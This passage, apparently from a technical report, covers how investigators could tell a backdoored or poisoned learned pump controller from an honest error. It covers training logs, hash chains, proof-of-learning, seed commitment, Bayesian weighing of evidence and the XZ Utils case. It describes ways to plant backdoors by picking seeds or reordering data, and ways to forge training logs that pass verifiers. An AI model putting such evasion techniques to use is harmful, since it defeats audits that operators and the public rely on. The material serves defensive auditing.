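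An attacker could also leave the shuffling code unchanged and only choose the seed. If honest training produces the dangerous response in 1% of runs, an attacker who trains 300 controllers with different seeds has a 95% chance of getting at least one that has it. The attacker can then release that controller with its genuine data, code and seed, and repeating the run will reproduce it exactly. Only evidence of the other runs, such as bills for computing time, would distinguish this from bad luck.

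## Which training records to keep, and how far to trust them

Most tests for undertraining, simulator error and poisoning depend on records that the vendor has to save during training. Once a controller has failed, nobody can recover the order of its training batches or a run that an engineer deleted. Operators therefore need to agree with the vendor, before training starts, on which records to keep and how to make them hard to change afterwards.

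### What to record

The table gives the question that each record helps answer, and what an investigator can no longer decide without it.

| Record | Question it helps answer | What stays undecided without it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator source code and compiled program | Was the simulator wrong, or did somebody alter it? | Whether one particular error caused the failure, since nobody can correct it and leave the rest unchanged |
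| Reward code | Did training reward the harmful action? | Whether the logged rewards came from the approved formula |
| Transitions, with commanded and executed actions | Did training cover the failing state, and did the simulator obey the controller? | Whether the controller was undertrained, and whether the simulator replaced its commands |
| Random draws | Was an odd result in the log an ordinary random disturbance? | Whether a mismatch in the replay audit is noise or tampering |
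| Data order | Did the program shuffle the data honestly? | Whether somebody planted a backdoor by reordering clean data |
| Checkpoints | When did the failure first appear? | Which stretch of training to search |
| Configuration, including the seed and starting weights | Can anyone repeat the run? | Whether a failure that doesn't return was bad luck or came from a different setting |
| Hardware and library versions | How far should two honest runs differ? | Whether a small difference in the weights is rounding or tampering |
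| Access logs | Which accounts could change the files, and when? | Whose work to examine after finding an altered file |
| Discarded runs | Did the vendor pick this controller from many? | Whether an unlucky seed was chance or a choice |

A doctored simulator could write the commanded action in both columns of the log. The second column is still useful because honest developers also replace some commands on purpose. If the log marks those steps, the replay audit can set them aside, which makes it easier to spot any other step where the physics doesn't match the command.

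The log should contain the random values as well as the seed. A vendor has little commercial reason to keep discarded runs, so the contract should at least require a register of every run, with its seed, the amount of computing it used and the reason it ended.

### What the records cost to store

Suppose each transition of the pump controller holds 24 numbers for the simulator's state before the step and 24 for the state after it. Twelve of each 24 are the readings that the controller receives, and the others are quantities it doesn't see, such as the pipe roughness drawn for that day. Three more numbers give the pump commands, three give what the pumps did, one is the reward and one marks the end of an episode. At four bytes a number, 100 million transitions take

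100,000,000 × 56 × 4 bytes = 22.4 gigabytes.

The other large records are smaller than that. If each update uses a batch of 256 transitions, recording which ones it used takes about a kilobyte, so a million updates need one gigabyte. A network with twelve inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and eight outputs has 5,512 parameters. A checkpoint should also include the running averages that many training algorithms keep for each parameter, which are needed to resume training exactly. With two averages per parameter, a checkpoint takes 66 kilobytes. 10,000 checkpoints take 0.66 gigabytes, and the whole record would fit on a cheap memory stick.

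Training records that include camera images are much larger. One uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels takes 921,600 bytes, so 100 million of them would take 92 terabytes. A vendor could save the simulator's state and redraw the images later, but that requires trusting the simulator, which is itself under suspicion.

Much of the research on training records deals with networks far larger than those in learned controllers. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that one scheme that saves the weights of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, needs 2.78 gigabytes of storage per training step. A method that is too demanding for a language model may be easy to use for a pump controller.

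### Making the log hard to alter

A hash chain ties each record to all the earlier ones. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, used one while training controllers on two small simulated tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a two-jointed arm. The hash after record t is

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ rₜ),

where rₜ is the record, H is the SHA-256 hash and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. Changing one reward in record 5,000 changes that record's hash and every hash after it. Liu's chain covered the transitions and also every update to the network, with a hash of the weights before and after each one.

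Keeping these records did not affect the training. The controllers were byte-for-byte identical to ones trained without the observer program. In an early version of the log, the hashes covered a counter and a label that had no effect on learning, so two identical runs produced different hashes. An investigator could easily have mistaken that for tampering. Liu fixed it by hashing only the data that affect the training.

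Someone who controls the whole log can defeat a hash chain by changing record 5,000, for example, and recomputing every hash after it. So the vendor has to send the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. A timestamping service can sign the hash and its arrival time without seeing the log. If training lasts eight days and the vendor sends a hash every hour, the outside party holds 192 hashes, or about six kilobytes. After an accident, the vendor has to produce a log that matches all of them. To remove poisoned transitions undetected, someone would have had to do it within an hour of their creation.

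If the vendor arranges the hashes as a Merkle tree, it can also disclose a single transition and prove that the transition belongs to the log. The transitions are the leaves, and each higher node is the hash of the two below it. For 100 million transitions, the proof needs 27 hashes, less than a kilobyte, and the other transitions stay secret.

A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, but the record could have been false from the start. Liu also replayed every logged transition in the simulator and required an exact match. Liu warns that neither timestamps nor replay can establish that the logging program recorded the run faithfully. Both tasks were small, and Liu did not test whether the replay works on different hardware.

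### What a signature shows

Vendors can also sign their files, which lets anyone check who approved a file and whether it has changed since. Several open standards apply this to software and models:

- **SLSA** defines levels of assurance for a record of which source code and build system produced a file. At the higher levels, a hosted build service generates and signs this record instead of the developer.
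- **in-toto** covers a chain of steps. Whoever carries out a step signs the hashes of its inputs and outputs, so an investigator can check that the simulator leaving the build step is the one that entered training.
- **OpenSSF Model Signing** puts one signature on a list of hashes for all the files of a model. For the pump controller this should include the scaling constants, so that nobody can swap them without breaking the signature.

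Reproducible builds strengthen the first link. If a build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. A reviewer who has read the simulator's source code can then compile it and compare hashes to confirm that the vendor's program came from that code.

A valid signature shows who vouched for a file, not whether its contents are harmless. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders added malicious code while the company was building its network-management software, and the company then signed the infected updates with its own key. An insider who adds a bonus to the reward code can likewise get it signed through the normal release process. The signature still helps afterwards, because it narrows the search to people and machines that could have changed the file before it was signed.

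These standards also treat training as a single step. The signed record may show which simulator and reward file went in and which network came out, but the 100 million transitions in between need a separate log.

### Proof-of-learning

The strongest check on a training log is to repeat the logged training and see whether it produces the deployed network. This should catch a vendor who trained on poisoned data but logged clean data, because the logged data would produce different weights.

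Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a protocol. They wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model and to check work done by untrusted computers. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, the examples used in each batch, hashes of the data, and settings such as the learning rate, which scales the size of each update. A verifier loads the saved weights Wₜ, repeats the next k steps to get W′ₜ₊ₖ, and accepts the interval if

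d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) < δ,

where d is the distance between the two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance. The tolerance has to be above zero because different hardware gives slightly different results. To save time, the verifier can check only the largest updates, on the theory that a forger would need some unusually large jumps.

### Forged proofs

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) soon described ways to forge such a log more cheaply than by training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that the practical version worked only when the saved weights were far apart, which a verifier can prevent. Their own attack has no such limit, and it needs no training at all:

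1. The forger takes the finished network and a random starting point, and fills in the checkpoints along a straight line between them. Each one is so close to the next that the gap is far below δ.
2. The forger claims a learning rate so small that a repeated step barely moves the weights.
3. The forger fills in everything else, including the training data, with arbitrary values.

When the verifier repeats a step, the weights hardly change, so they end up within δ of the next checkpoint. On two image classifiers, the forged logs passed even though the verifier checked every update. A second attack targeted verifiers that check only the five largest updates in each pass through the data. The forger computed five large updates honestly and invented the rest.

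A vendor could use the same trick to present a backdoored controller as the product of clean data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how two valid-looking logs can then end at the same weights, so that nobody can tell which examples trained the model. An investigator who read the settings would probably question a learning rate close to zero, and a contract that fixed the settings in advance would block this forgery. Fang and colleagues still conclude that nobody can build a provably secure scheme for verifying training logs without a better understanding of how deep learning works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to forgery as unsolved.

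### Repeating a run on different hardware

The forgery exploits the tolerance, which exists because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different types of graphics processors add numbers in different orders, so the weights they compute drift apart over millions of operations.

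Srivastava and colleagues eliminated the drift for three types of graphics processor. The trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds each layer's result to 32 bits, which erases most differences between processors. Occasionally a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that one processor would round up and another down. The trainer logs the rounding direction in these cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. Both then get identical weights, so the tolerance can be zero. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

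If rerunning the training reproduces the weights exactly, the two sides can compare hashes of their weights. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from the halfway point, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. This finds the first disputed step among a million in about 20 comparisons, and a judge then has to repeat only that step.

The method has a small loophole because the trainer could choose some of the logged rounding directions. The researchers argue that the trainer can't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because every resulting model is still trained with the approved data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to later work. The auditor also needs the training data and the weights.

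Training should be easier to repeat exactly for a plant controller, because a network with 5,512 parameters can train on one ordinary processor that always adds numbers in the same order. The simulator has to be repeatable too, which can be difficult if many copies run at once and return their results in varying order. With the log of transitions, an investigator can repeat the network's updates without rerunning the simulator, and check the simulator separately.

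### Checking a sample of the steps

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is one of two schemes from 2026 that try to make this kind of check practical for routine use. It allows for differences between hardware but measures them more carefully than proof-of-learning does. It compares gradients, the directions in which each batch pushes the weights, and sets the allowed difference from honest runs on ten types of graphics processor. The trainer commits to its results before a committee picks random intervals to repeat. When the committee checked 5% of the intervals, each 2,000 steps long, total computation rose by 14.3%.

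The researchers then attacked several checks by nudging training towards chosen wrong answers, as far as each check allowed. At intervals of 2,000 steps, the attack got past a proof-of-learning check for every target on two of three models and for 11% of targets on the third. It never succeeded under the researchers' own limit. Ordinary tests would have missed the manipulation. In one experiment, an image classifier gave all ten of the attacker's chosen wrong answers, while its overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the training algorithm's running averages and assume that most of the committee is honest.

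In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) build a signed, append-only record of every update and repeat a random 1% of updates during training. Saving all the weights each time would be too slow, so they multiply the weights by a fixed set of random directions and hash the much smaller result. Anyone who wants to alter the weights without changing that result has to alter a great many of them. The record slowed training by at most 19% on language models with up to two billion parameters. It also lets an outsider check whether a particular example was used in training.

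The fast version relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the record. Liu and Sharma state that they assume the trainer can't forge or modify this program. A determined vendor with months to study it might manage to, so the assumption matters a great deal when the vendor is a suspect.

As in the replay audit, a random sample can miss a small alteration. If the verifier repeats 1% of the updates, an attacker who altered 300 of them escapes detection about 5% of the time, but one who altered ten escapes 90% of the time. After an accident, an investigator with the full log can repeat every update instead.

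A poisoned simulator is a worse problem for all these schemes. In the Daze attack, the trigger appears on 1% of steps, so about 92% of batches of 256 transitions contain it. Almost any sample of updates would include affected ones, but they would all pass the check because the training program did process the logged transitions, which were already poisoned. The schemes show that the trainer followed the declared procedure on the declared data, but an investigator still has to examine both for poison.

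### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor check the training without seeing the data, which repeating the training would require. The trainer rewrites the computation as a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that it knows values satisfying all of them, without revealing the values. Checking the proof takes seconds or less, but producing it is slow.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because it runs for a long time, involves randomness, and every step depends on the one before. Kaizen, a 2024 proof scheme for deep networks, needed 22 minutes per training step on a small image classifier according to Srivastava and colleagues, or about 15 according to Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *zkLLMPoT*. Proving has become faster since, at least for fine-tuning, which changes only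 a small part of a model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report two to four minutes per step for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, which is still about a thousand times longer than the step itself.

A plant controller is small enough that proving its training updates may be practical. Liu and Sharma cite a system that proves an update to a network with ten million parameters in under a second. At that speed, a million updates would take less than 12 days, and a network with a few thousand parameters might take much less time. To rule out a doctored simulator, the vendor would also have to prove that each transition followed from the approved hydraulic equations, which would probably take much more computation.

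Trusted hardware is a faster alternative. A protected area of the processor runs the training and signs a statement identifying the code it ran. Xia and colleagues note that users must then trust the chip's maker and the design of the protected area. Srivastava and colleagues add that clients lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one device.

### Taking the random numbers out of the trainer's hands

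Even a complete and truthful record can't expose a backdoor that somebody planted by choosing the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for some simple learning methods and described three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them honestly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one is honest.

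A utility and its vendor could do this with two parties:

1. The vendor fixes the simulator, reward code, data and settings, and gives the utility their hashes.
2. The vendor picks a random number and gives the utility its hash.
3. The utility picks its own random number and sends it to the vendor.
4. The vendor reveals its number, and the utility checks it against the hash.
5. Both sides hash the two numbers together to get the seed, and the training program derives all its random values from that seed.

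Neither side can steer the result, because the vendor commits to its number before seeing the utility's, and the utility chooses its own without knowing the vendor's. It is just as important that the vendor fixes the settings before the seed is known. Otherwise, it could try hundreds of harmless-looking settings and keep the one that produced the desired fault.

A dishonest vendor could still abandon a run that turned out well, blame a crash and ask for a new seed. The utility should record every such request and insist that the vendor resume a crashed run from its last checkpoint. Outside randomness also makes logs harder to forge, because a forged log has to start from weights the forger didn't choose.

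Goldwasser and colleagues point out that these remedies suit a client who buys only computing power. A utility usually also buys the vendor's expertise, so the vendor designs the simulator and the reward. Properly generated random numbers don't make either of those trustworthy.

### Tying training data to its contributors

If several utilities pool their logs to train a shared controller, an investigator also needs to know whose data caused the failure. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes CalTrain, an early system for this. Contributors send encrypted data to a server, which decrypts it only inside protected hardware. After training, the system stores, for each example, the label, the contributor, a hash of the data and a fingerprint, which is the activity the example produces in the network's second-to-last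 layer.

When the model makes a mistake, an investigator computes the fingerprint of the failing input and looks for the closest stored fingerprints with the same label. The system identifies their contributors, who then hand over the matching examples. The investigator uses the hashes to check whether these are the data used in training. The contributors' other data stay private.

Gu and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model with a backdoor that made it identify anyone as the actor A. J. Buckley if a small stamp appeared in the corner of the picture. For a stamped picture of the director Ridley Scott, the closest training examples were all poisoned. For the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, the closest nine also included three ordinary pictures of women mislabelled as Buckley. Of the original pictures labelled as Buckley, 24% were plainly of someone else. Gu and colleagues attribute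 the misidentification of Tomlinson to both the poison and the innocent mislabelling, so this kind of search can implicate careless contributors as well as malicious ones.

Running part of the training in protected hardware made training 6 to 22% slower. The design depends on contributors agreeing to hand over their data, which a utility can't do if it has deleted its logs. A matching hash proves that the data are the ones used in training, but the contributor may have falsified them beforehand.

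### What laws and official guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies some AI in water, gas, heating and electricity supply as high-risk. Such systems must log events automatically while they operate, and vendors and operators must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Vendors must keep technical documentation for ten years, including descriptions of the system's design, its training methods, where the training data came from and how the vendor tested the system. After a serious incident, the vendor must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

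These duties may not apply to the pump controller. The high-risk category covers "safety components", which the Act's preamble describes as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. It gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A controller that only decides which pumps to run might fall outside that category.

The original text applied these duties from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so the original date may not hold. Systems already in service when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly.

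Even where the Act applies, the automatic logs record the controller's operation, not its training. The documentation should cover the configuration and the origin of the data, at least in outline. The Act doesn't specifically require it to include individual transitions, random draws, data order, checkpoints or discarded runs.

American guidance is voluntary for most operators. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency, CISA and partner agencies, comes closest to matching the table. It recommends hashes and digital signatures for training data, and a signed, append-only ledger of every change to the data. These measures suit a fixed file of plant records, but they don't cover a controller that generates its own data in a simulator. In that case, an investigator also needs the executed actions and the random draws. The guidance from CISA and its partners on AI in operational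 technology advises operators to press vendors for transparency about the AI in their products, but doesn't list training records.

NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) advises developers to track where a model came from, including its libraries and training pipelines. It is written for much larger models than a plant controller. Like the other documents, it does not cover data order or discarded runs, the two records that would expose a backdoor planted without poisoned data. For now, an operator who wants the full set of records has to get it by contract.

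### When the vendor will not disclose

A vendor may refuse to hand over training records because they contain trade secrets or another customer's data. If the contract doesn't cover access, the operator may have to go to court, and meanwhile the vendor may delete files under its normal retention policy. In the EU, the AI Act lets the authorities demand the training data of a high-risk system, and its source code when other checks have proved insufficient. The operator doesn't have this power, and the authorities can't obtain records the vendor never kept.

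With escrow, the vendor deposits an encrypted copy of the training records with a third party in advance, and the contract lists the events that release it, such as an overflow while the controller is in command. The escrow agent or a hired specialist should test the deposit on the day it arrives, because the vendor could leave records out by mistake or on purpose. The tester should build the simulator from the deposited source code, repeat a stretch of training, and check that the resulting weights match the next checkpoint. The tester should also check that the last checkpoint's weights match the network the operator received.

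If a vendor won't let the records leave its premises, an independent auditor can examine them there and report only the findings. The auditor should bring reviewed copies of the replay tools and choose which parts of the log to check. Srivastava and colleagues point out that this works only with auditors whom the trainer is willing to trust with its weights. Under their protocol, a trainer who doesn't answer within a set time fails the audit, and that rule is worth copying into a contract.

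Cryptography offers a third way, though it is less mature. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the vendor commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the hidden data and get answers with proofs. An investigator might ask how many transitions combined a full tank with almost no demand, and what the average reward was for running every pump. Liang and colleagues propose a scheme for language models that proves only how a finished model performs. The vendor commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the tests, so it can't adapt the model to them. A similar scheme could let an investigator map a sealed controller's failure region and be sure that the answers came from the deployed network, but it would reveal nothing about how the controller was trained.

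The least demanding option is for the vendor to give the operator only the hourly hashes and keep the log itself. The operator can't read the log from the hashes, and providing them doesn't oblige the vendor to disclose the log later. But if a court or regulator orders disclosure, the hashes will show whether the log has changed since training.

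## Weighing the evidence and judging intent

An investigator may find that a failure depends on a maintenance flag, that the training log contains entries nobody can explain, and that the vendor blames a bug in the simulator. Investigators can use probability theory to combine such evidence. Chockalingam and colleagues used it for a similar problem in water management, distinguishing a faulty sensor from a sabotaged one.

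### The floodgate network

In *Distinguishing Attacks and Failures in Industrial Control Systems*, Chockalingam (2020) uses a Bayesian network to weigh attacks against technical failures. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. Chockalingam's network covers a water-level sensor at a Dutch floodgate whose reading does not match a physical scale.

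The network has three layers. The middle layer holds the cause, either an intentional attack or an accidental technical failure. The top layer holds eight contributory factors. Five make an attack more likely: easy physical access to the sensor, easy network access, software in the sensor, missing firmware updates, and no check on the integrity of its data. The other three make a technical failure more likely: poor maintenance, no shielding against electromagnetic interference, and a location exposed to weather, marine growth or passing ships. The bottom layer holds test results, such as whether a second sensor is also wrong.

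Eight yes-or-no factors have 256 combinations, too many for experts to judge one by one. The researchers used a shortcut, the DeMorgan model, which needs only nine numbers. In its usual form, the probability of an attack is

[1 − (1 − v₀) Π(1 − vᵢ)] × Π(1 − dⱼ),

where each vᵢ is the strength of a factor that is present and favours an attack, each dⱼ is the strength of one that favours a failure, and v₀ covers routes to an attack that nobody listed. Suppose v₀ is 0.05, easy physical access has a strength of 0.4 and poor maintenance has 0.6. Easy access alone then gives a 43% chance of an attack, and adding poor maintenance lowers it to 17%.

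The researchers could not get the real probabilities from records because experts reported few or no attacks on Dutch water infrastructure and the operators' failure reports were too sensitive to share. Instead, they asked ten safety and security experts, five in a workshop and five by questionnaire, and averaged the answers with equal weight. Most of the answers they plotted were fairly close together. This agreement doesn't show that the answers were accurate, since hardly any of the experts can have seen an attack.

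In the first of two invented scenarios, outsiders can't easily reach the sensor, maintenance is poor, marine growth is likely, the cable has deteriorated, and the sensor reads correctly after cleaning. The network gives a technical failure the highest probability. In the second, maintenance is good and the location is sheltered, but outsiders can easily reach the sensor, and a second sensor is also wrong. The network rates an attack as the more likely cause.

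Neither scenario tests the network, because both results follow from what the experts had already said. The researchers had no access to a working floodgate or a suitable test bed, so they did not check the network against real attacks. They leave open how much confidence an operator should have in it and warn that its numbers apply only to one type of floodgate in one setting.

*A Prototype Tool for Distinguishing Attacks and Technical Failures* (Abbas, Chockalingam and colleagues, 2021) adds to this line of work with software that updates the starting probabilities from past incidents or expert opinion. IFE, a Norwegian research institute, has added a framework for the next step, identifying which route an attacker took or which part failed.

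### Adapting the network to a learned controller

For a learned controller, the middle layer needs more than two causes, because undertraining, simulator error, a faulty reward and poisoning require different repairs. The DeMorgan model handles only yes-or-no variables, so an investigator would have to fill in larger tables or compare the causes two at a time. The contributory factors would include who could change the simulator, whether anyone outside the vendor had reviewed it, and how well training covered rare states. The test results would come from replays, retraining and code review.

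The floodgate network also assumes that test results are independent of one another once the cause is known. This is a poor assumption for a learned controller, because several tests may detect the same few lines of code.

An investigator can run every test on controllers with planted backdoors, as when checking a scanner, and on others with known simulator errors. This is easier than running such trials on physical equipment, since nobody can sabotage fifty floodgates to see what happens. The trials measure how likely each test result is under each cause, but only for the kinds of backdoor and error that the investigator thought of. They can't show how often people plant backdoors.

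### A worked case

Suppose the maintenance flag was on when a water main burst, and the controller started every pump. Retraining the controller on more cases of full tanks and low demand did not fix the failure, so undertraining is unlikely to be the cause. The main remaining alternative to poisoning is simulator error, which here includes test code that an engineer left in by mistake. This case is invented, and all its probabilities are assumed.

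The calculation uses the odds form of Bayes' theorem, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets it out:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The prior odds are the probability of poisoning divided by the probability of simulator error, before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under poisoning divided by its probability under simulator error. A ratio above 1 favours poisoning, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

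Simulators nearly always contain errors, and there is no public record of a poisoned plant controller, so the case starts from assumed odds of 1,000 to 1 against poisoning.

| Evidence | Assumed probability under poisoning | Assumed probability under simulator error | Likelihood ratio | Odds of poisoning to simulator error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 1,000 (assumed) |
| The failure returns in 18 of 20 retrained controllers | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
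| The failure depends on the maintenance flag, which has no physical meaning | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 1 to 50 |
| The replay audit finds unexplained changes to the controller's commands | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 1 to 1 |
| The shipped simulator contains code that is missing from the reviewed source | 0.5 | 0.005 | 100 | 100 to 1 |

The 18 recurrences don't help distinguish a planted routine from an honest error. All 20 controllers trained in the original simulator, so either would have carried over. The encyclopedia describes the same situation in the British case of Sally Clark, whose conviction for murdering her two baby sons was overturned on appeal. Both boys would have died whether the cause was murder or illness, so the two deaths had a likelihood ratio of 1.

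A different retraining experiment would show whether the failure comes from a wrong valve pressure that also appears in the source or from code that exists only in the shipped program. The investigator could compile a new simulator from the reviewed source and train 20 more controllers in it. The failure should return if the valve pressure is the cause and disappear if the extra code is.

The flag's probability under simulator error is as high as 0.02 because a flag that stayed at zero throughout training can disturb a clean network when somebody first sets it. The ratio of 100 for the shipped code makes sense only if the extra code alters commands and the rest of the shipped program matches the reviewed source. Honest vendors often release source that is a few revisions away from the program they used, and a mismatch of that kind deserves a ratio close to 1.

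### How far to trust the result

Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to a 99% probability of poisoning, assuming one of the two explanations is true. This figure depends heavily on the prior. The three informative results have a combined ratio of 20 × 50 × 100 = 100,000, so someone who starts with prior odds of 1 to 100,000 ends at even odds on the same evidence. Nobody has data to settle which prior is right, so an investigator can report the combined ratio and let the people who have to decide apply several priors.

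People often ignore the prior. In the encyclopedia's example, blood at a crime scene matches a defendant, but it would also match 5% of unrelated people. If the defendant had only a 1% chance of being the source before the test, the match raises that chance to about 17%, not to the 95% that people infer by subtracting 5% from 100%. In the same way, the 0.005 in the last row of the table is not the probability that the vendor is innocent.

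The ratios are uncertain too. If each of the three is three times too high, the combined ratio is 27 times too high, and the final odds fall from 100 to 1 to about 4 to 1. The smallest probabilities are the hardest to support. If 20 honest simulators all pass the replay audit, the true failure rate could still be 14%, which would cut the ratio for that row from 50 to under 4. Supporting the assumed 1% by experiment would take about 300 honest simulators.

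### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying ratios is valid only if each one takes account of the evidence before it. For two results, E₁ and E₂, and an explanation H,

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H and E₁).

Experts have left out the last condition in court. In 1964 a Los Angeles prosecutor asked a mathematician to multiply the frequencies of features such as a beard, a moustache, blond hair and a ponytail. The result was that 1 couple in 12 million would match, and the jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins. California's supreme court reversed the conviction. Multiplying the frequencies was wrong because men with beards are more likely to have moustaches. In the Clark case, a paediatrician squared the chance of one sudden infant death, 1 in 8,543, to get 1 in 73 million for two. His calculation ignored the genes and surroundings that the brothers shared.

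The pumping-station table may contain the same mistake. Under simulator error, it lists a probability of 0.02 for the flag result and 0.01 for the replay result, which multiply to 0.0002. But suppose one simulator error in 500 is a forgotten test routine that reads the maintenance flag and replaces commands. That routine would produce both results, so their joint probability is at least 0.002, ten times the multiplied figure. The combined ratio for the two rows then falls from 1,000 to about 100. Even if the last row keeps its ratio of 100, the final odds are only about 10 to 1.

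Repeating a test in another form causes the same problem. The constant-action test might show that the flag overrides everything else the controller learned, and a scanner might reconstruct the flag as a trigger. Both results reflect a fact already counted, so neither justifies another factor of 20. Drawing the network before assigning numbers helps, because results that share a possible source then have arrows coming from the same point.

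After this correction, most of the remaining doubt concerns the forgotten test routine. It would leave the same traces in the log and the network as a planted backdoor, so more tests of the controller won't help much. The investigator has to find out why somebody wrote the code.

### From tampering to intent

The XZ Utils backdoor is a well-documented case of deliberate tampering, though in ordinary software. XZ Utils is a compression package found on many Linux systems, and on some of them the remote-login program OpenSSH loads part of it. Somebody using the name Jia Tan hid code in the package that would let an attacker run commands on a machine without logging in. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that the investigation began with odd symptoms, including logins that took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

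**Concealment** was extensive. Part of the backdoor existed only in the packaged releases, not in the public source repository. The rest was scrambled inside files presented as tests for the compression software. The script that installed it ran only during a Debian or RPM package build, which Freund thought was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. The backdoor also contained code that checked for some debugging tools and kept it off when they were present. Accidental bugs sometimes disappear under a debugger too, but that happens because the debugger changes the program's timing.

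A difference between a release and its source code is weaker evidence. Cox (2024) notes in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* that releases normally contain extra files of the kind that carried the backdoor, so the suspicious sign was that somebody had modified the file, not that it was there. Similarly, simulator vendors scramble code to protect trade secrets, so an investigator has to look at what the scrambled code does.

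Purpose is often the best guide to intent. Freund found that no test in the first backdoored release used the supposed test files. Suppose the pump vendor says its hidden routine imitates lost network messages. Such a routine should drop commands regardless of what the controller ordered. If it drops only commands other than "all pumps on", its behavior doesn't match the explanation, and it works like the attack that Rathbun and colleagues built. An investigator can also ask for the design document, bug report or test that required the code. A missing document is weak evidence, since developers often don't write one.

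**The commit history**, the record of who changed which file and when, can show a pattern that no single change reveals. Cox traces Jia Tan's first contribution to October 2021. That contribution and many later ones were harmless. In 2022, people who appear nowhere else on the internet wrote to the project's overworked maintainer, Lasse Collin, to complain about slow progress and press for a new maintainer. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in February 2024 Jia Tan added the backdoor.

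How people respond when a problem comes to light is also informative. The first backdoored version caused errors in a memory-checking tool. Jia Tan published a supposed fix that was a distraction, then replaced the files containing the hidden code the next day, saying in the accompanying note that the new files came from a fixed random seed so that others could reproduce them. Freund used this behaviour to weigh whether the person behind the account was directly involved or somebody had thoroughly compromised that person's computer. Freund thought a compromise was less likely because the account holder had discussed the "fixes" on several mailing lists.

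The details of a commit are easier to misread than its pattern. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Colomar (2024) looked for clues in the time zones of Jia Tan's changes. Some recent changes showed a zone two hours ahead of universal time instead of the usual eight. These were Collin's changes, which Jia Tan had reapplied with a setting that copied the original dates, and Colomar withdrew the clue as a "red herring". The remaining entries all showed the eight-hour zone, but anyone can set a computer's clock to any zone.

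**Access** narrows the list of suspects but does not show which of them planted the backdoor. A malicious release under a vendor's name may not have come from the vendor. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how attackers stole GitHub credentials using a leaked key that nobody had revoked. They then took over a release pipeline and published a package that installed a backdoor.

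Suppose a commit to the pump simulator carries an engineer's account name. If the engineer is guilty, assume a 50% chance that they used their own account, since a careful saboteur might avoid it. If the culprit is a thief who stole only that engineer's password, the chance is nearly 100%. The account name therefore favours the thief over the engineer by about two to one. It counts against the engineer only in comparison with people who could not access the account.

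A backdoor is most useful to somebody who can trigger it, so it also matters who had that access. If the vendor's remote-support staff can switch the maintenance flag and one of them did so that night without a work order, the investigator has a lead that connects training to the incident. If an alarm routine sets the flag automatically after every burst main, nobody had to act that night, but the person who wrote the code isn't cleared, because they may have known about the routine. A trigger that nobody outside the plant could produce makes an outside attacker less likely, though one might have planted the backdoor and waited for an accident to set it off.

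### When sabotage looks like a mistake

Five days after hiding the backdoor, Jia Tan made a change that could pass for carelessness. The XZ Utils build script compiles a short test program to check for Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can access. Jia Tan added a subtle typo that kept the test program from compiling, so the script always treated Landlock as unavailable. The record lists Collin as the committer. Cox thinks it more likely that Collin missed the typo than that Jia Tan forged the name.

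People regard the XZ typo as sabotage because the account behind it had also planted a backdoor, which could not have been an accident. The typo alone would not have been evidence of sabotage, because programmers make such errors every day and a saboteur can pick one that an honest colleague might have made. The same is true of a wrong relief-valve pressure in a simulator. A plausible mistake also gives the saboteur an excuse if someone discovers it.

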